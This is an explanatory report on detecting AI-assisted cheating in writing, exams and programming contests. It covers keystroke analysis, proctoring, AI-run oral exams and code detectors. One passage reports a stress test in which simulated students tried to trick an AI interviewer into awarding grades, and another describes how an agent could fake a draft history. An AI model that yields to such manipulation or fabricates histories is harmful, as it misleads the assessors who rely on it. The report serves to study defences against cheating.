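People composing a text work out what to say and how to word it as they type, so they tend to pause for a second or more before a new idea, type a clause in a quick burst, and go back to delete or insert something. Someone copying a finished text doesn't have to make these decisions, so they usually type more steadily and in order from the first sentence to the last.

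Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, turns part of this reasoning into a number. If writers pause to work out difficult content, longer pauses should come before harder words. The measure ranks the words by difficulty (for instance, by how surprising they are to a language model), ranks the pauses before them by length, and calculates how well the two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words:

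Correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

If five words are ranked by difficulty from 1 to 5 and the pauses before them rank 3, 2, 1, 5 and 4, the squared differences between the ranks add up to 10 and the correlation is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. If the pauses rank 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3, the sum is 18 and the correlation is 0.1. Condrey gives a typical range of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying.

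Those two ranges come from typing datasets with different people and tasks, so some of the gap may have other causes. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, also tested a classifier that combined a version of this measure with six other features on essays by 4,971 writers. It reached an AUROC of 0.83, but the attacks in that test were only pasted text and artificial typing, so whether the measure would catch a student retyping an essay is still unknown.

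### How well can software separate composing from copying?

Two other studies did record people copying. In *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), 34 participants answered questions unaided and then, in a second session, retyped answers from ChatGPT. Another 90 people, mostly students on a course about language models, wrote their own answers first and later reworded ChatGPT's. The researchers told all of them to use ChatGPT, so they had no reason to hide it.

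The second study, *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security* (Niu, Shih and colleagues, 2025), used real cases of cheating on the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home under remote supervision. The researchers collected 12,000 answers to five-minute writing tasks from tests in which proctors had confirmed the use of outside material, and 126,000 from tests with no sign of cheating. They held back a fifth of the answers to test their model.

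| Type of copying | Who copied | Copied text missed | Original text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retyping ChatGPT's answer | 34 participants, on instruction | 4.0% | 12.2% |
| Rewording ChatGPT's answer | 90 participants, on instruction | 15.9% | 26.3% |
| Copy-typing in a real test | Duolingo test takers | 58.6% | 1% |

The first two rows show results for one of three classifiers that Mehta and colleagues tried, scored on stretches of 1,000 keystrokes. The error rates follow the paper's stated definitions, but the paper swaps the names of the two errors in places, so it isn't certain which is which. A different classifier did better on the reworded answers, with both error rates at about 17%.

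Even the low error rates for retyping may be too optimistic. Everyone wrote unaided first and used ChatGPT second, so practice could explain some of the difference in typing. The classifier also used spelling mistakes and types of word, so its results depended partly on the text itself. When the researchers trained it on two older collections of typing and tested it on the ChatGPT sessions, it missed 94.9% of the AI-assisted text. A school therefore can't assume that a system trained on other people's typing will work on its own students.

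Bucknell University, where one of the researchers works, said in August 2026 that the study captures patterns that are hard to replicate through copying or paraphrasing. The results for reworded text don't justify much confidence in that claim. If 10% of passages came from AI and the error rates in the second row held, about three-quarters of the flags would be wrong.

Niu and colleagues' model is more useful because they fixed the false positive rate at 1%. At the same base rate, about 82% of its flags would be correct, though it would miss more than half of the copy-typists despite an AUROC of 0.95. The sequence of keystrokes mattered, since a model given only totals and averages, such as the number of long pauses, detected 12.6% of the copied answers at the same false positive rate, compared with 41.4% for the full model.

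The model wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest test takers in Eastern Asia and 0.2% in North America. Niu and colleagues call the differences small, but a false flag was about 12 times as likely in Eastern Asia, unless the data from there contained more undetected cheats. The researchers want a human proctor to confirm any flag before anyone acts on it. Duolingo's proctors can check a flag against video of the test, which a teacher would not have for an essay written at home.

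### A human typist is not necessarily the author

The main objection to keystroke evidence is that a person can copy-type text from a source such as a second screen, and the log will still record real human typing. Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, reports that all 879 copy-typing sessions pooled from three collections passed a check based only on timing.

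That check used a threshold meant to separate people from software, so it was unlikely to stop a person copying text. The 879 sessions included the 34 from the ChatGPT retyping experiment, in which a trained classifier distinguished most copying from composing. Timing therefore provides some information about composing, but a product advertised only as confirming "human typing" might not use that information.

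Condrey goes further and offers a proof that timing carries no information about where the words came from, once we know the text and the person's typing habits. The proof assumes that composing leaves no extra trace in the timing. Condrey accepts that it does leave one, but argues that it is too small to use without rejecting many honest writers. In the 34 ChatGPT sessions, the simple timing measure barely differed between composing and copying. The Duolingo results are more encouraging, as the model caught two in five copy-typists with few false flags.

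Neither study shows what happens when copyists know that their typing rhythm is being checked and try to disguise it. The Duolingo cheats wanted to avoid detection, but they may have been thinking mainly about the camera. Mehta and colleagues did test artificial keystroke records. Two of their classifiers accepted at least 93% of these at first. After retraining on similar records, the two classifiers accepted none, but the researchers warn that this doesn't imply protection against other methods.

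Pasted text is much easier to catch than retyped text. Ranjith's *Developing a Behavioural and System-Level Tool to Detect AI Generated Content* describes a student prototype at Trinity College Dublin that identified 91% of text pasted from outside sources but only 22% of text retyped from them. The project was small, but the gap has a general cause. Software can record a paste directly as a single event, but it has to infer from typing rhythm that someone is retyping a source.

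### What drafts and abandoned ideas add

A fuller record shows how the argument developed as well as how the text was typed. Suppose a student writes a first draft that blames inflation on rising wages. A week later she adds figures that don't support that explanation, deletes two paragraphs and starts again with energy prices. One example in the final essay makes sense only as a leftover from the first version. This is better evidence that she composed the essay than a long pause would be, because the changes have to be consistent with each other and with the finished text. A copied essay would normally appear in its final order, with no abandoned arguments.

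Condrey proposes an automatic check of whether revisions fit together in meaning, but has not tested it. The closest thing to a real-world trial is review by human investigators, such as the forensic review of drafts for the Caine Prize, and nobody knows how often such investigators are wrong.

Extensive revision also doesn't prove that the writer started from their own text. *Tracking Editorial Footprints* studied 15 undergraduates who edited a rough draft in Google Docs with ChatGPT's help, once quickly and once thoroughly. The researchers treat the drafting and revision steps as evidence of how a writer works with AI. A student could spend hours working on a text whose argument came from a chatbot. Ideas are even harder to trace, because a student can discuss the essay with a chatbot on a phone and then compose every sentence. The keystroke log would correctly show that the student composed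 the text, but not that the argument was borrowed.

Clarity keeps a transcript of the student's conversations with its own AI assistant, so a teacher can see exactly what the student asked for. An outside AI agent that operates the editor through the student's account is a bigger problem, because it could in principle write early drafts, discard ideas and revise. The versions would fit together because one system produced them all, and the history would still list the student's account as the author of every change. Mehta and colleagues tested artificial timing but not entirely invented histories, so the size of this threat remains unknown.

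Agents weaken evidence that exists only in the author's own files more than they weaken evidence that other people hold, such as a tutor's comments on an early draft or dated emails to an editor. An organisation can also ask the writer to talk through the changes, or compare several kinds of file, as illustration contests can do with sketches and layers.

### Who bears the costs?

*LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025) describes keystroke logging as less intrusive than video surveillance, which is also expensive to review. But typing rhythm can identify a person. Niu and colleagues built a second model to detect whether the same person had taken two tests, as a paid helper might. Using keystrokes and mouse movements, it recognised 89% of matching pairs at a 1% false positive rate, more than double the share of copy-typists their other model caught. Their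 logs were therefore better for linking tests to the same person than for showing whether that person had composed the answer. That helps a test provider, but it also means that a university that keeps keystroke logs is storing biometric data.

Condrey suggests rounding all times down to multiples of 5 milliseconds. This hardly changes a one-second pause but blurs the tiny timing differences between keystrokes that identify people. The privacy gain has been projected but not measured.

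Disabled writers may have no ordinary typing to record. Someone who dictates produces few keystrokes, and Mills, a college writing teacher who supports process reports, found in *Trying out Grammarly Authorship Beta* that the program wrongly marked voice-typed text as pasted. Condrey also lists people with motor impairments, screen-reader users, children and slow typists among those whose timing the method could misread. Second-language writers may pause over hard words even when copying, so the method could mistake their copying for composing.

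In *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features in Longitudinal Student Writing*, Babalola, Buddarapu and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a teacher could avoid these problems by comparing students with their own past work. They analysed 8,576 writing sessions by 423 pupils at two American middle schools. For each typing feature, they calculated the share of the variation that came from lasting differences between pupils. The share is 1 if each pupil always writes the same way, and 0 if knowing who the writer is tells us nothing about that feature.

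Consistency was at or near 0 for most features, including most of those about revision. The main exception was typing speed within words, which reached 0.68 in one group, but this is a motor habit and reveals little about who had the ideas. Adults may be more consistent than pupils aged about 12 to 14, but a single session with few revisions is weak evidence that a student cheated.

Some honest writers have no record of their process because they write by hand, work offline, overwrite the same file or plan a whole essay in their heads. If an organisation demands proof only after a text has been flagged, it shifts the burden of proof to the accused, and those who never expected to need evidence are among the least able to meet it. A missing record is suspicious only if the rules asked for one in advance and gave everyone a practical way to keep it.

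### When writers choose to keep a record

The best reply to these objections is that a voluntary record can help someone whom a detector has wrongly flagged. Grammarly makes this case for Authorship, whose reports give students something to show besides the finished text. Students decide whether to share the reports. Without a record, an innocent student may have only a denial to answer a detector's score.

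A record of the writing process is more useful the harder it is for a cheat to fake. In the earlier example, a flag had a 48% chance of being right. If the student's keystroke log then passed a check as accurate as Duolingo's, the chance that AI wrote the essay would fall only to about 35%, because the check would pass about 59% of copy-typists as well as 99% of honest students. A failed check would raise the chance to about 97%. These figures assume that the detector and the keystroke check make independent errors, and that anyone who used AI retyped the text. Dated drafts with a tutor's comments are harder to fake, so they could clear a student more convincingly.

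Sharing these records isn't always voluntary. St. John's University's *What is Grammarly Authorship LTI in Canvas?* says that the version of Authorship for the teaching platform Canvas can send the report to the teacher automatically with the assignment. LSUA's *What Is Clarity?* tells instructors that submissions through its Turnitin activity generate Clarity data automatically. Even where sharing is optional, students who decline may look guilty once most of their classmates agree. A university can reduce that pressure by promising not to count a missing record against anyone, and by offering another way to respond to a flag, such as a conversation about the essay. Prize organizers who want to see drafts should say so when they open for entries, because writers can't go back and record how they wrote a story.

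## Do supervised and oral exams keep AI out?

Universities and exam boards can also watch people work, instead of working out afterwards how they did it. Many stopped in 2020, when the pandemic moved exams into students' homes, and some kept home exams because they cost less and students liked them. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) tested whether markers would notice AI-written answers in such exams.

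### Exams that nobody watches

In summer 2023 the researchers submitted answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, on behalf of 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading. The 63 submissions covered five modules, three with short answers and two with 1,500-word essays. Real students took the same exams at home and were allowed to use their books and the internet, but not AI. The markers knew nothing about the study. The researchers removed some reference lists and formatted the essays but otherwise left the AI's text unchanged.

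Markers did not flag 94% of the 63 submissions. They flagged the other four for poor practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. On average, the AI submissions scored just over half a degree classification (about five percentage points) above the real students. The exception was the only final-year module, where the AI essays scored towards the bottom of the range, but there were only three of them.

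The 94% figure is no longer a good estimate of how much AI work would go unnoticed. The exam software had no AI detector, and the best commercial detectors now catch nearly all unedited text from plain prompts. But real cheats can edit the text, and newer models write better answers than GPT-4 did. Some of the real students had probably used AI too, so the gap in marks may not be a gap between AI and purely human work.

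### What supervision can observe

Supervision can combine several checks, each with its own blind spot:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proctor in the room | Who is sitting the exam, notes, phones, talking | Small or disguised devices |
| Remote proctoring by webcam | The candidate's face and voice, and part of the room | Anything outside the picture |
| Locked browser | Attempts to open other programs on the exam computer | A second device or another person |
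| Device search at the door | Phones, watches and other recognisable objects | Devices that look like ordinary objects |

The main difference between a test centre and a home is who controls the surroundings. A test centre provides the computer and the desk, and its staff can walk behind a candidate. At home, the candidate arranges everything that the camera doesn't show. Duolingo's confirmed cases show that remote proctors do catch people, but not how many cheats they miss.

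An experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands suggests that automatic flags can miss a lot of cheating. In 2021 Bergmans and colleagues had 30 computer science students take a test under Proctorio, a remote proctoring program, and told six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six, and a human reviewer caught one. The sample was tiny and the students had more technical skill than most, but software that caught most cheats would be unlikely to miss all six.

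Remote proctoring also wrongly flags candidates, some groups more than others. Yoder-Himes and colleagues found in 2022 that automated proctoring software at an American university flagged students with darker skin more often than others, probably in part because the software has trouble detecting a dark-skinned face in a poor webcam picture and records the candidate as absent. Programs that count looking away, moving or speaking as suspicious can also flag disabled candidates who have tics, read questions aloud or need breaks. A human reviewer may clear them, but they still have to wait for a result and perhaps explain a medical condition to a stranger.

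### The return to test centres

Two large testing organisations have largely stopped offering remote exams. One of them, ACCA, a professional body for accountants with almost 260,000 members, stopped selling remote versions of its on-demand exams on November 4, 2025, and moved its scheduled exams into test centres from March 2026. With few exceptions, candidates can sit an exam at home only in countries that have no test centre.

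In its notice to candidates, ACCA cites only security concerns "as technology evolves". But Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026) reports that ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, said cheating had become too sophisticated for the existing safeguards, and that ACCA thought AI had brought the problem to a "tipping point".

The Law School Admission Council (LSAC) made a similar change to the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Since August 2026, almost everyone has had to take it in a test centre. Krinsky announced the decision for the council in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*, giving security as the main reason and not mentioning AI. The Daily Texan (2026) reports that the council had already suspended online testing in China in August 2025 over concerns that companies and test takers were promoting cheating.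 The decision is therefore good evidence that remote proctoring failed to satisfy the council, but weaker evidence that chatbots were the reason.

The council published one useful comparison between remote and test-centre candidates. About 40% of candidates took the LSAT remotely, but they accounted for most of the score holds, which are results delayed while the council checks for misconduct. If "most" means just over half, a remote candidate was about 1.5 times as likely as one in a centre to have a score held. The difference could be due to more cheating, more false alarms or both. Remote candidates also made up most of those who couldn't finish because of a technical or other problem.

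Test centres require some candidates to travel long distances. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints from ACCA students that Northern Ireland has one centre and Devon and Cornwall have none, and that one student faces a 280-mile round trip. For the LSAT, Krinsky's *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* gives the limit for a travel exception as 180 miles each way or three hours' travel. The ACCA student, at 140 miles each way, would not qualify on distance alone.

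The two bodies also treat disability differently. The council allows a remote test, with a person watching live, if a centre can't provide a medical accommodation the council has approved. According to its notice, ACCA instead offers extra support inside its centres. This is harder on candidates who can't leave home, but it leaves fewer remote exams to monitor.

### Phones, earpieces and glasses

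A test centre keeps AI out only if its staff stop candidates from bringing in devices. In *Malpractice in GCSE, AS and A level*, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, reports 5,025 cases of student malpractice in summer 2025 across the main school exams taken at 16 and 18. Phones and other communication devices accounted for 2,225 of them, or 44.3%. Only 0.3% of students received a penalty for malpractice of any kind.

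These figures don't measure AI cheating. Forgetting a phone in a pocket breaks the same rule as photographing the questions, and a student whose earpiece nobody notices isn't counted. The low number of cases may mean that little cheating happens in supervised exams, or that invigilators (the British term for proctors) are better at spotting phones than newer devices.

Smart glasses are the main new worry because they look much like ordinary glasses but can carry a camera, a link to a phone and an in-lens display that only the wearer can read. Ofqual's *Cheating in exams with high-tech smart devices poses growing threat* reports that its head, Ian Bauckham, warned about such displays in June 2026, when companies were advertising smart glasses and invisible earpieces on social media. In November he wrote to exam boards about wearables. Tes' *Exam boards race to train staff to stop cheating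 using wearable tech* (2026) reports that boards must train invigilators to deal with them before next summer's exams.

Most confirmed cases of cheating with smart glasses come from Asia. South China Agricultural University disciplined several students in 2026 for bringing smart glasses and other devices into final exams, according to Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026). Jung's *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (2026) describes several recent cases in South Korea that have pushed universities to revise their rules. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many people cheat this way, because the known cases include only people who were caught.

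CNA's *Smart glasses off, please* (2026) reports that several Chinese provinces inspected candidates' glasses at the 2026 university entrance exam. Exam halls can't ban glasses as they ban phones, because many candidates can't read the paper without them. At the Guangdong university, students said staff checked black-framed glasses especially thoroughly. Thick frames have more room for electronics, but most people who wear them just need glasses to see, and staff will have to check more kinds of frame as manufacturers make the parts smaller.

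Paper exams keep candidates from using the exam computer to reach a chatbot, but they don't stop anyone from photographing the page with a camera in a pair of glasses.

### What an oral exam tests

An examiner can also ask people about their work. Fortune (2026) quotes Clay Shirky, a vice provost at New York University (NYU), on instructors who now say, "I need to look my students in the eye". In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) report that many students at NYU's business school who had submitted good project analyses could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class.

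An oral exam tests understanding, which is only indirect evidence of authorship. Suppose a student has AI write her inflation essay, then studies it until she can defend every step and answer follow-up questions. She passes, although she wrote none of it. Ipeirotis and Rizakos accept this outcome because a student who can do that has learned the material. A lecturer may agree, but the judges of a story prize could not, because the prize is for writing the story. A student who did write her own essay may also do badly because she is nervous or wrote it months ago.

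Oral exams take many staff hours because an examiner can usually question only one student at a time. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours. At that rate, a course of 600 would need 300 hours. Some large courses have held oral exams by using teams of teaching assistants and simple pass/fail marking.

Examiners also differ in how strict they are. In a British clinical exam for doctors that Challen and Zilles cite, the examiner's strictness alone changed about one pass/fail result in 25. A fixed script makes examiners more consistent but stops them from following up on unexpected answers, and those follow-ups are the main reason to hold an oral exam.

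### Exams run by AI

Ipeirotis and Rizakos had AI conduct the final exam for two AI product management classes of 36 and 37 students. Students took it at home when they chose. A synthetic voice asked about the student's own project, then about a business case from the course, with follow-up questions based on the answers. The exams lasted 22 minutes on average in the first class and 30 in the second. Three AI models from different companies then graded each transcript out of 20, read one another's reasoning and revised their scores, and one of them gave the final grade.

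Grading cost about $0.29 per student for the first class and $0.96 for the second, on top of a $99 monthly subscription for the voice service. Without the subscription, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 per student, or $3,400 for 1,000 students. Two human graders at $25 an hour would cost about $25,000 for the same number of students. Writing the questions and marking scheme took four to eight hours per exam.

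The graders' agreement looks high but needs care. Ipeirotis and Rizakos measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much the graders disagreed with how much they would have disagreed by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the first class, alpha was 0.52 when the models graded independently, so they disagreed about half as much as chance would predict. It rose to 0.86 after they read one another's grades. In the second class, it rose from 0.65 to 0.90. The later grades can't count as three independent opinions. The transcripts contain specific arguments for changing scores, which is encouraging, but the researchers can't rule out that the models simply conformed.

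Agreement also doesn't show that the grades were right. The instructor and an assistant graded all 36 exams in the first class, and the instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model. He accepted most of the stricter models' lower scores after reading their evidence, but this was not a blind test because he had already seen the AI grades. Nobody has yet had experts regrade a random sample without seeing the AI's marks.

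The AI examiner made some mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. It was told to pick one of eight cases at random but chose the same one in six of the first seven exams, which would have let early students warn later ones. It asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, and it interrupted students who had paused to think. For the second class, the researchers used ordinary code to pick the case and check for multiple questions, which reduced multiple-question turns to 11%. They also lengthened the pause before the system spoke from 5 seconds to 15, but students still complained of interruptions.

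AI-run oral exams taken at home don't keep AI out either. Students recorded themselves by webcam, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that a fluent student who repeated answers from a second AI system might leave no sign in the transcript or the video. These exams save examiners time, but they don't remove the risk of cheating at home that led ACCA and the LSAT's owner to bring candidates back into test centres.

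Challen and Zilles tried a version that can run in a supervised room. Their students at the University of Illinois typed answers to an AI interviewer. A second AI, hidden from the students, held the marking scheme and chose what to ask next. The interviewer never received the model answers, so students couldn't get it to reveal them. A 20-minute conversation cost about 25 cents. After voluntary practice sessions, the course used the system in a proctored exam in May 2026.

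Before any student used the system, the researchers tested it on 11 simulated students, including six who knew nothing and tried to trick it into giving them a grade. All six failed. But the researchers had revised the system until it gave the results they wanted, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new trick. The class had only 11 students, and the researchers' later review of real transcripts found that the grading needed to separate the student's ideas from those the interviewer had supplied.

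### Anxiety, accent and bias

In surveys of the NYU students, 83% of the 30 respondents in the first class found the AI exam more stressful than a written one, as did 63% of the 32 in the second. Before the second class took the exam, the researchers fixed some of the faults and replaced a clone of a professor's voice that students called "aggressive" and "condescending". Just over half of each group would have preferred a written exam. Even so, about two-thirds said the AI exam had tested their actual understanding.

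The effect on anxious students varies. Some who had special arrangements for anxiety said the AI examiner was less stressful than their usual exams. Students who think in another language, stutter or need longer to form a sentence may lose marks for slowness that wouldn't show in a written exam. Several students had feared that the system wouldn't understand their accents, but one international student said afterwards that the real difficulty was putting thoughts into English under pressure.

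Oral exams also remove anonymity. The Reading markers didn't know whose work they were reading, but a human oral examiner hears the student's accent and usually sees their face. Grading from a transcript, as at NYU, removes some of those cues if the speech recognition works equally well for every accent. Ipeirotis and Rizakos didn't measure whether it does, and they didn't compare grades across groups of students. They recommend adjustable time limits, a practice run and a text version for people who can't use the voice format.

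### What doesn't fit in an exam room

A supervised exam shows what a person can do in a particular room, in a set time and with the tools allowed. For arithmetic or a language test, that may be close to what the organisation wants to know. Supervision works badly for a dissertation, whose author has to find a question, read for months and abandon ideas that fail. No proctor can watch all of that, and a two-hour exam on the same subject would test different skills.

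A supervised exam that forbids AI also can't assess work that people normally do with AI. An accountant who will use AI every day needs to know when its answer is wrong, and the exam doesn't test that directly. The exam could allow an approved AI system and record how candidates used it, but they would still have a time limit.

One response is to divide assessments into two kinds. In supervised ones, the university controls which tools students may use and relies on the results to certify what they can do alone. In open ones, students may use AI, and the university doesn't try to police it. The University of Sydney calls its version the "two-lane" approach. The argument for it is that an unenforceable ban rewards students who break it. Scarfe and colleagues similarly argue that supervised exams could protect exam results but leave coursework exposed, and that universities should learn to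 build AI into assessment.

One objection to such a split is that students who let AI do their coursework in the open half may never learn the skill it was meant to teach. Bauckham raises this problem in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisation chief executives about malpractice* (2026), and he wants boards to authenticate coursework more rigorously rather than open it to AI. Dyson's *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (2026) reports that written coursework will also face "far more scrutiny" in England's reformed qualifications. Ofqual's position still depends on teachers being able to tell who wrote the coursework, which the Reading markers could not do.

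Others object to giving in-person exams more weight. Scarfe and colleagues note that take-home exams depend less on memory and suit students who have mental health conditions or responsibilities that make it hard to get to campus. Moving most of the marks into exam halls would disadvantage those students most.

If open work carries enough weight, a student can also fail the supervised exam and still pass the course. Suppose open work counts for 60% of the mark, the supervised exam counts for 40%, and the pass mark is 40. A student who lets AI do all the open work scores 70 on it but only 30 in the exam. The overall mark is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54, well above the pass mark. A university that wants the exam to certify anything therefore has to require a separate pass in it.

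As an alternative to a strict division, Ipeirotis and Rizakos suggest following every written assignment with a short pass/fail conversation about it, which they price at roughly $1 per ten minutes. For 1,000 students with five assignments each, that comes to about $5,000. Students could write with whatever tools they liked, but would have to understand the result. The university would need to supervise the conversations to prevent live coaching. Typed conversations would be easier to supervise, because 30 people can type in the same room but can't all talk at once.

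## How can employers and programming contests tell who solved the problem?

Most programming contests and many hiring tests take place online, with nobody watching. On Codeforces, the largest contest platform, entrants typically get about two hours to solve five or so problems. Software runs each submitted program on hidden test cases and reports whether it gives the right answers. The organisers therefore know whether a program works, but not who worked out the solution. Employers who send out coding tests have the same difficulty, and they also need to know whether the candidate could do similar work once hired.

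### Why code is hard to attribute

Two strangers may write almost the same ten lines to find the largest number in a list, because nearly every correct program goes through the list and keeps track of the largest number so far. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) cites a study of Moss, a program that universities use to find similar code. On some tasks with solutions of about ten lines, Moss flagged 93% of submissions, although nothing else suggested cheating.

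Longer programs vary more from one programmer to another. Dickey, who teaches competitive programming at Purdue University, found that even students who always worked out their solutions together wrote very different code, as long as they didn't look at each other's.

But programmers can rename variables or reorder steps without changing what their code does. Moss can still match code after renaming, but it can miss heavier rewriting. AI adds a more basic problem, because a similarity check needs a second copy to compare with, and a chatbot can write a new solution for each person who asks. Dickey cites experiments in which ChatGPT's programs were less similar to students' programs than the students' programs were to each other.

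### Detectors for AI-written code

Watermarks are weak in code, so an organiser who wants to test a finished program mostly has to rely on detectors. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, compared several on 11,773 files that AI had written or changed and 2,541 that people had written. A file counted as AI-involved even if AI had written only a small part of it. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the human files, the average results over six kinds of AI involvement were:

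| Detector | AI-involved files caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Six statistical methods, including Binoculars | 0.3% to 0.9% | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| DroidDetect, a trained classifier | 36.1% | 0.80 |
| The researchers' own detector | 48.4% | 0.85 |

The statistical methods did no better than chance. They rely on machine writing being more predictable than human writing, which was not the case even for files that AI had written from scratch.

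Xu and colleagues instead trained one copy of a small code model on AI-written files and another on human ones. For each token, their detector compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

Score = log P(token, AI-trained copy) − log P(token, human-trained copy)

If the AI-trained copy gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the human-trained copy gives it 0.2, the token's score is positive, which suggests AI wrote it. A token scores zero if both copies give it the same probability, so code doesn't score as AI-written just because it is predictable. The basic version averages these scores over the file. The version in the table also looks at blocks of lines, which helps when AI wrote only part of a program.

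Code written partly by AI remains the hardest to detect. The strongest earlier classifier had an AUROC of about 0.95 on files that AI had written from scratch, but only 0.65 and 0.57 when AI had changed or filled in sections of human code. *Droid* (2025), which introduced DroidDetect, likewise found that detection got harder as more of the original human code remained. When DroidDetect misclassified deliberately disguised AI code, it more often labeled the code human-written than assigned it to another machine-made class.

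The false positive rate deteriorated less than the catch rate. Xu and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from software projects started before 2022. Contest solutions are usually much shorter than such files, so an organiser can't assume the same rate.

Even a detector with a 1% false-positive rate would flag many honest people in a large contest. If 400 of 20,000 entrants used AI and each entrant submitted one program, the detector would catch about 194 of the cheats and wrongly flag 196 honest people. If the organiser disqualified everyone flagged, about half of those disqualified would be honest.

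### What contests forbid

Codeforces restricted AI in September 2024. Its founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, wrote that contestants may use AI to translate a problem and complete minor pieces of code, but not to find the solution, write the main logic or fix a rejected program. If two entrants' programs match and the code wasn't publicly available before the round, Codeforces treats the match as evidence of cheating. This can catch entrants who submit the same AI-generated program, but not an entrant whose AI-generated program is unique. When a user pointed this out, the reply was that online contests "cannot enforce all the rules strictly".

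The Japanese platform AtCoder has changed its rules several times. In 2025 it held one of its top-level Grand Contests without a rule against AI. In *We will hold AtCoder Grand Contest 073*, the administrator, maroonrk, apologised but let the results count towards ratings, because cancelling them would have punished people under a rule that didn't exist when they competed. Later Grand Contests would ban AI.

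AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) also banned AI code completion, on the grounds that nobody could draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable suggestions. But in August 2026, *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) allowed certain completion tools in AtCoder's short heuristic contests, where entrants keep improving an imperfect solution. These contests require far more typing, and AtCoder judged that the tools don't replace the thinking. The same change banned chatbots, which entrants could previously use for ideas and code. One reason was that people who could pay for better models and more attempts had an advantage.

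LakeCTF, a computer security contest, banned LLMs completely. Its *The no-LLM policy* discusses compromises such as allowing only free models, but LakeCTF preferred a rule that everyone understands. A simple ban prevents arguments about what counts as minor help, but it doesn't make breaches any easier to see in the submitted work.

A contest can also stop ranking people. Advent of Code, a popular series of December puzzles, removed its global leaderboard in 2025, and this year's event doesn't have one either, according to the Advent of Code (2026) page. The creator, Eric Wastl, says he removed it because of stress, attacks on the site, and people who wrongly concluded from their times that they were bad programmers. He doesn't list AI as a reason, though he discourages its use in a separate answer. Groups can still run private leaderboards with their own rules, which may work better among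 friends or colleagues who know each other's ability.

The Atari Homebrew Awards ended altogether in 2026, after eight years, over AI-made entries, according to Chalk (2026), in *AI kills another coding competition*.

### Looking for suspicious results

Organisers can also ask whether a result is believable for the person who submitted it. If a beginner solves the hardest problem in a round but skips the easier ones, the pattern is suspicious whatever the code looks like.

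Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR*, analysed 336 rated Codeforces contests from 2022 to 2025, with about 4.8 million individual participations. Codeforces removed 0.18% of entrants in Division 1, its highest division, 1.8% in Division 2, and 2% to 3% in the two lowest divisions. The rates didn't jump after the AI rule took effect, and in two divisions they fell slightly. That could mean few people cheated with AI, or that the checks missed them.

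The researchers therefore looked for unusual timing. They took contestants with at least three accepted solutions and calculated how much the gaps between those solutions varied:

Coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Gaps of 20, 20 and 21 minutes give a value below 0.03, while gaps of 4, 15 and 38 minutes give one above 0.7. A person usually needs longer for harder problems, so nearly equal gaps might be a sign that a program is producing the answers. The number of contestants with values below 0.2 grew sharply in several divisions after the rule, and tens of thousands of cases fell below 0.05.

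Pan and colleagues don't treat this as proof against anyone. Three accepted solutions may leave only two gaps to compare, so a low score can also occur by chance. If people solved problems at random moments, roughly one in 25 of those with two gaps would score below 0.05. Chance alone wouldn't explain the growth, but it could account for many of the individual cases.

Chess organisers have a similar problem, since a phone can run a program that beats any human player. Statistical screening checks whether a player's moves match a strong program's choices more often than expected for the player's rating. Suppose, with invented figures, that a player should match the program on half of all moves but does so on 130 out of 200 over several games. The calculation is the same as for a green-list watermark, and z is again about 4.2. If the moves were independent, fewer than one honest player in 50,000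 would match that often.

A programming contest produces far fewer observations. In the discussion under a 2025 post by Um_nik, who had just coordinated a Codeforces round, one reply describes a contestant who has a 50% chance of solving a certain problem, gets the idea from a chatbot and writes the code personally. The code matches the contestant's usual style, and solving the problem isn't surprising. An honest contestant with the same odds would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing this in ten contests in a row, so about 20 out of 20,000 honest regulars would manage it. The cheat's rating would also rise after each success, making each later success look less unusual.

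Screening by results works best against crude cheating. In the round that Um_nik coordinated, a problem worth 4,500 points got more correct solutions than one worth 3,000. Codeforces later removed many of the suspected cheats, but honest entrants had already lost time by skipping the easier problem, because the live scoreboard made the harder one look easy.

The removals may have affected honest people too. One person, replying unofficially, called some of the methods "very questionable" and said there might have been several false positives. A low-rated entrant may have seen a similar problem before or know one area of mathematics unusually well.

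An official at another platform told Pan and colleagues that the risk of wrongly punishing a normal participant was well below 0.01%. The evidence was that organisers had reversed only a handful of penalties out of thousands. But officials also said that appeals in AI cases rarely succeed, so there may have been more mistakes than reversals.

Some organisers have found stronger evidence by setting traps. Community moderators described leaking solutions that failed on one obscure test case. Hundreds of submissions then failed on that case, which showed that people were rewriting and sharing the leaked code. One honest contestant could make the same mistake, but hundreds are very unlikely to.

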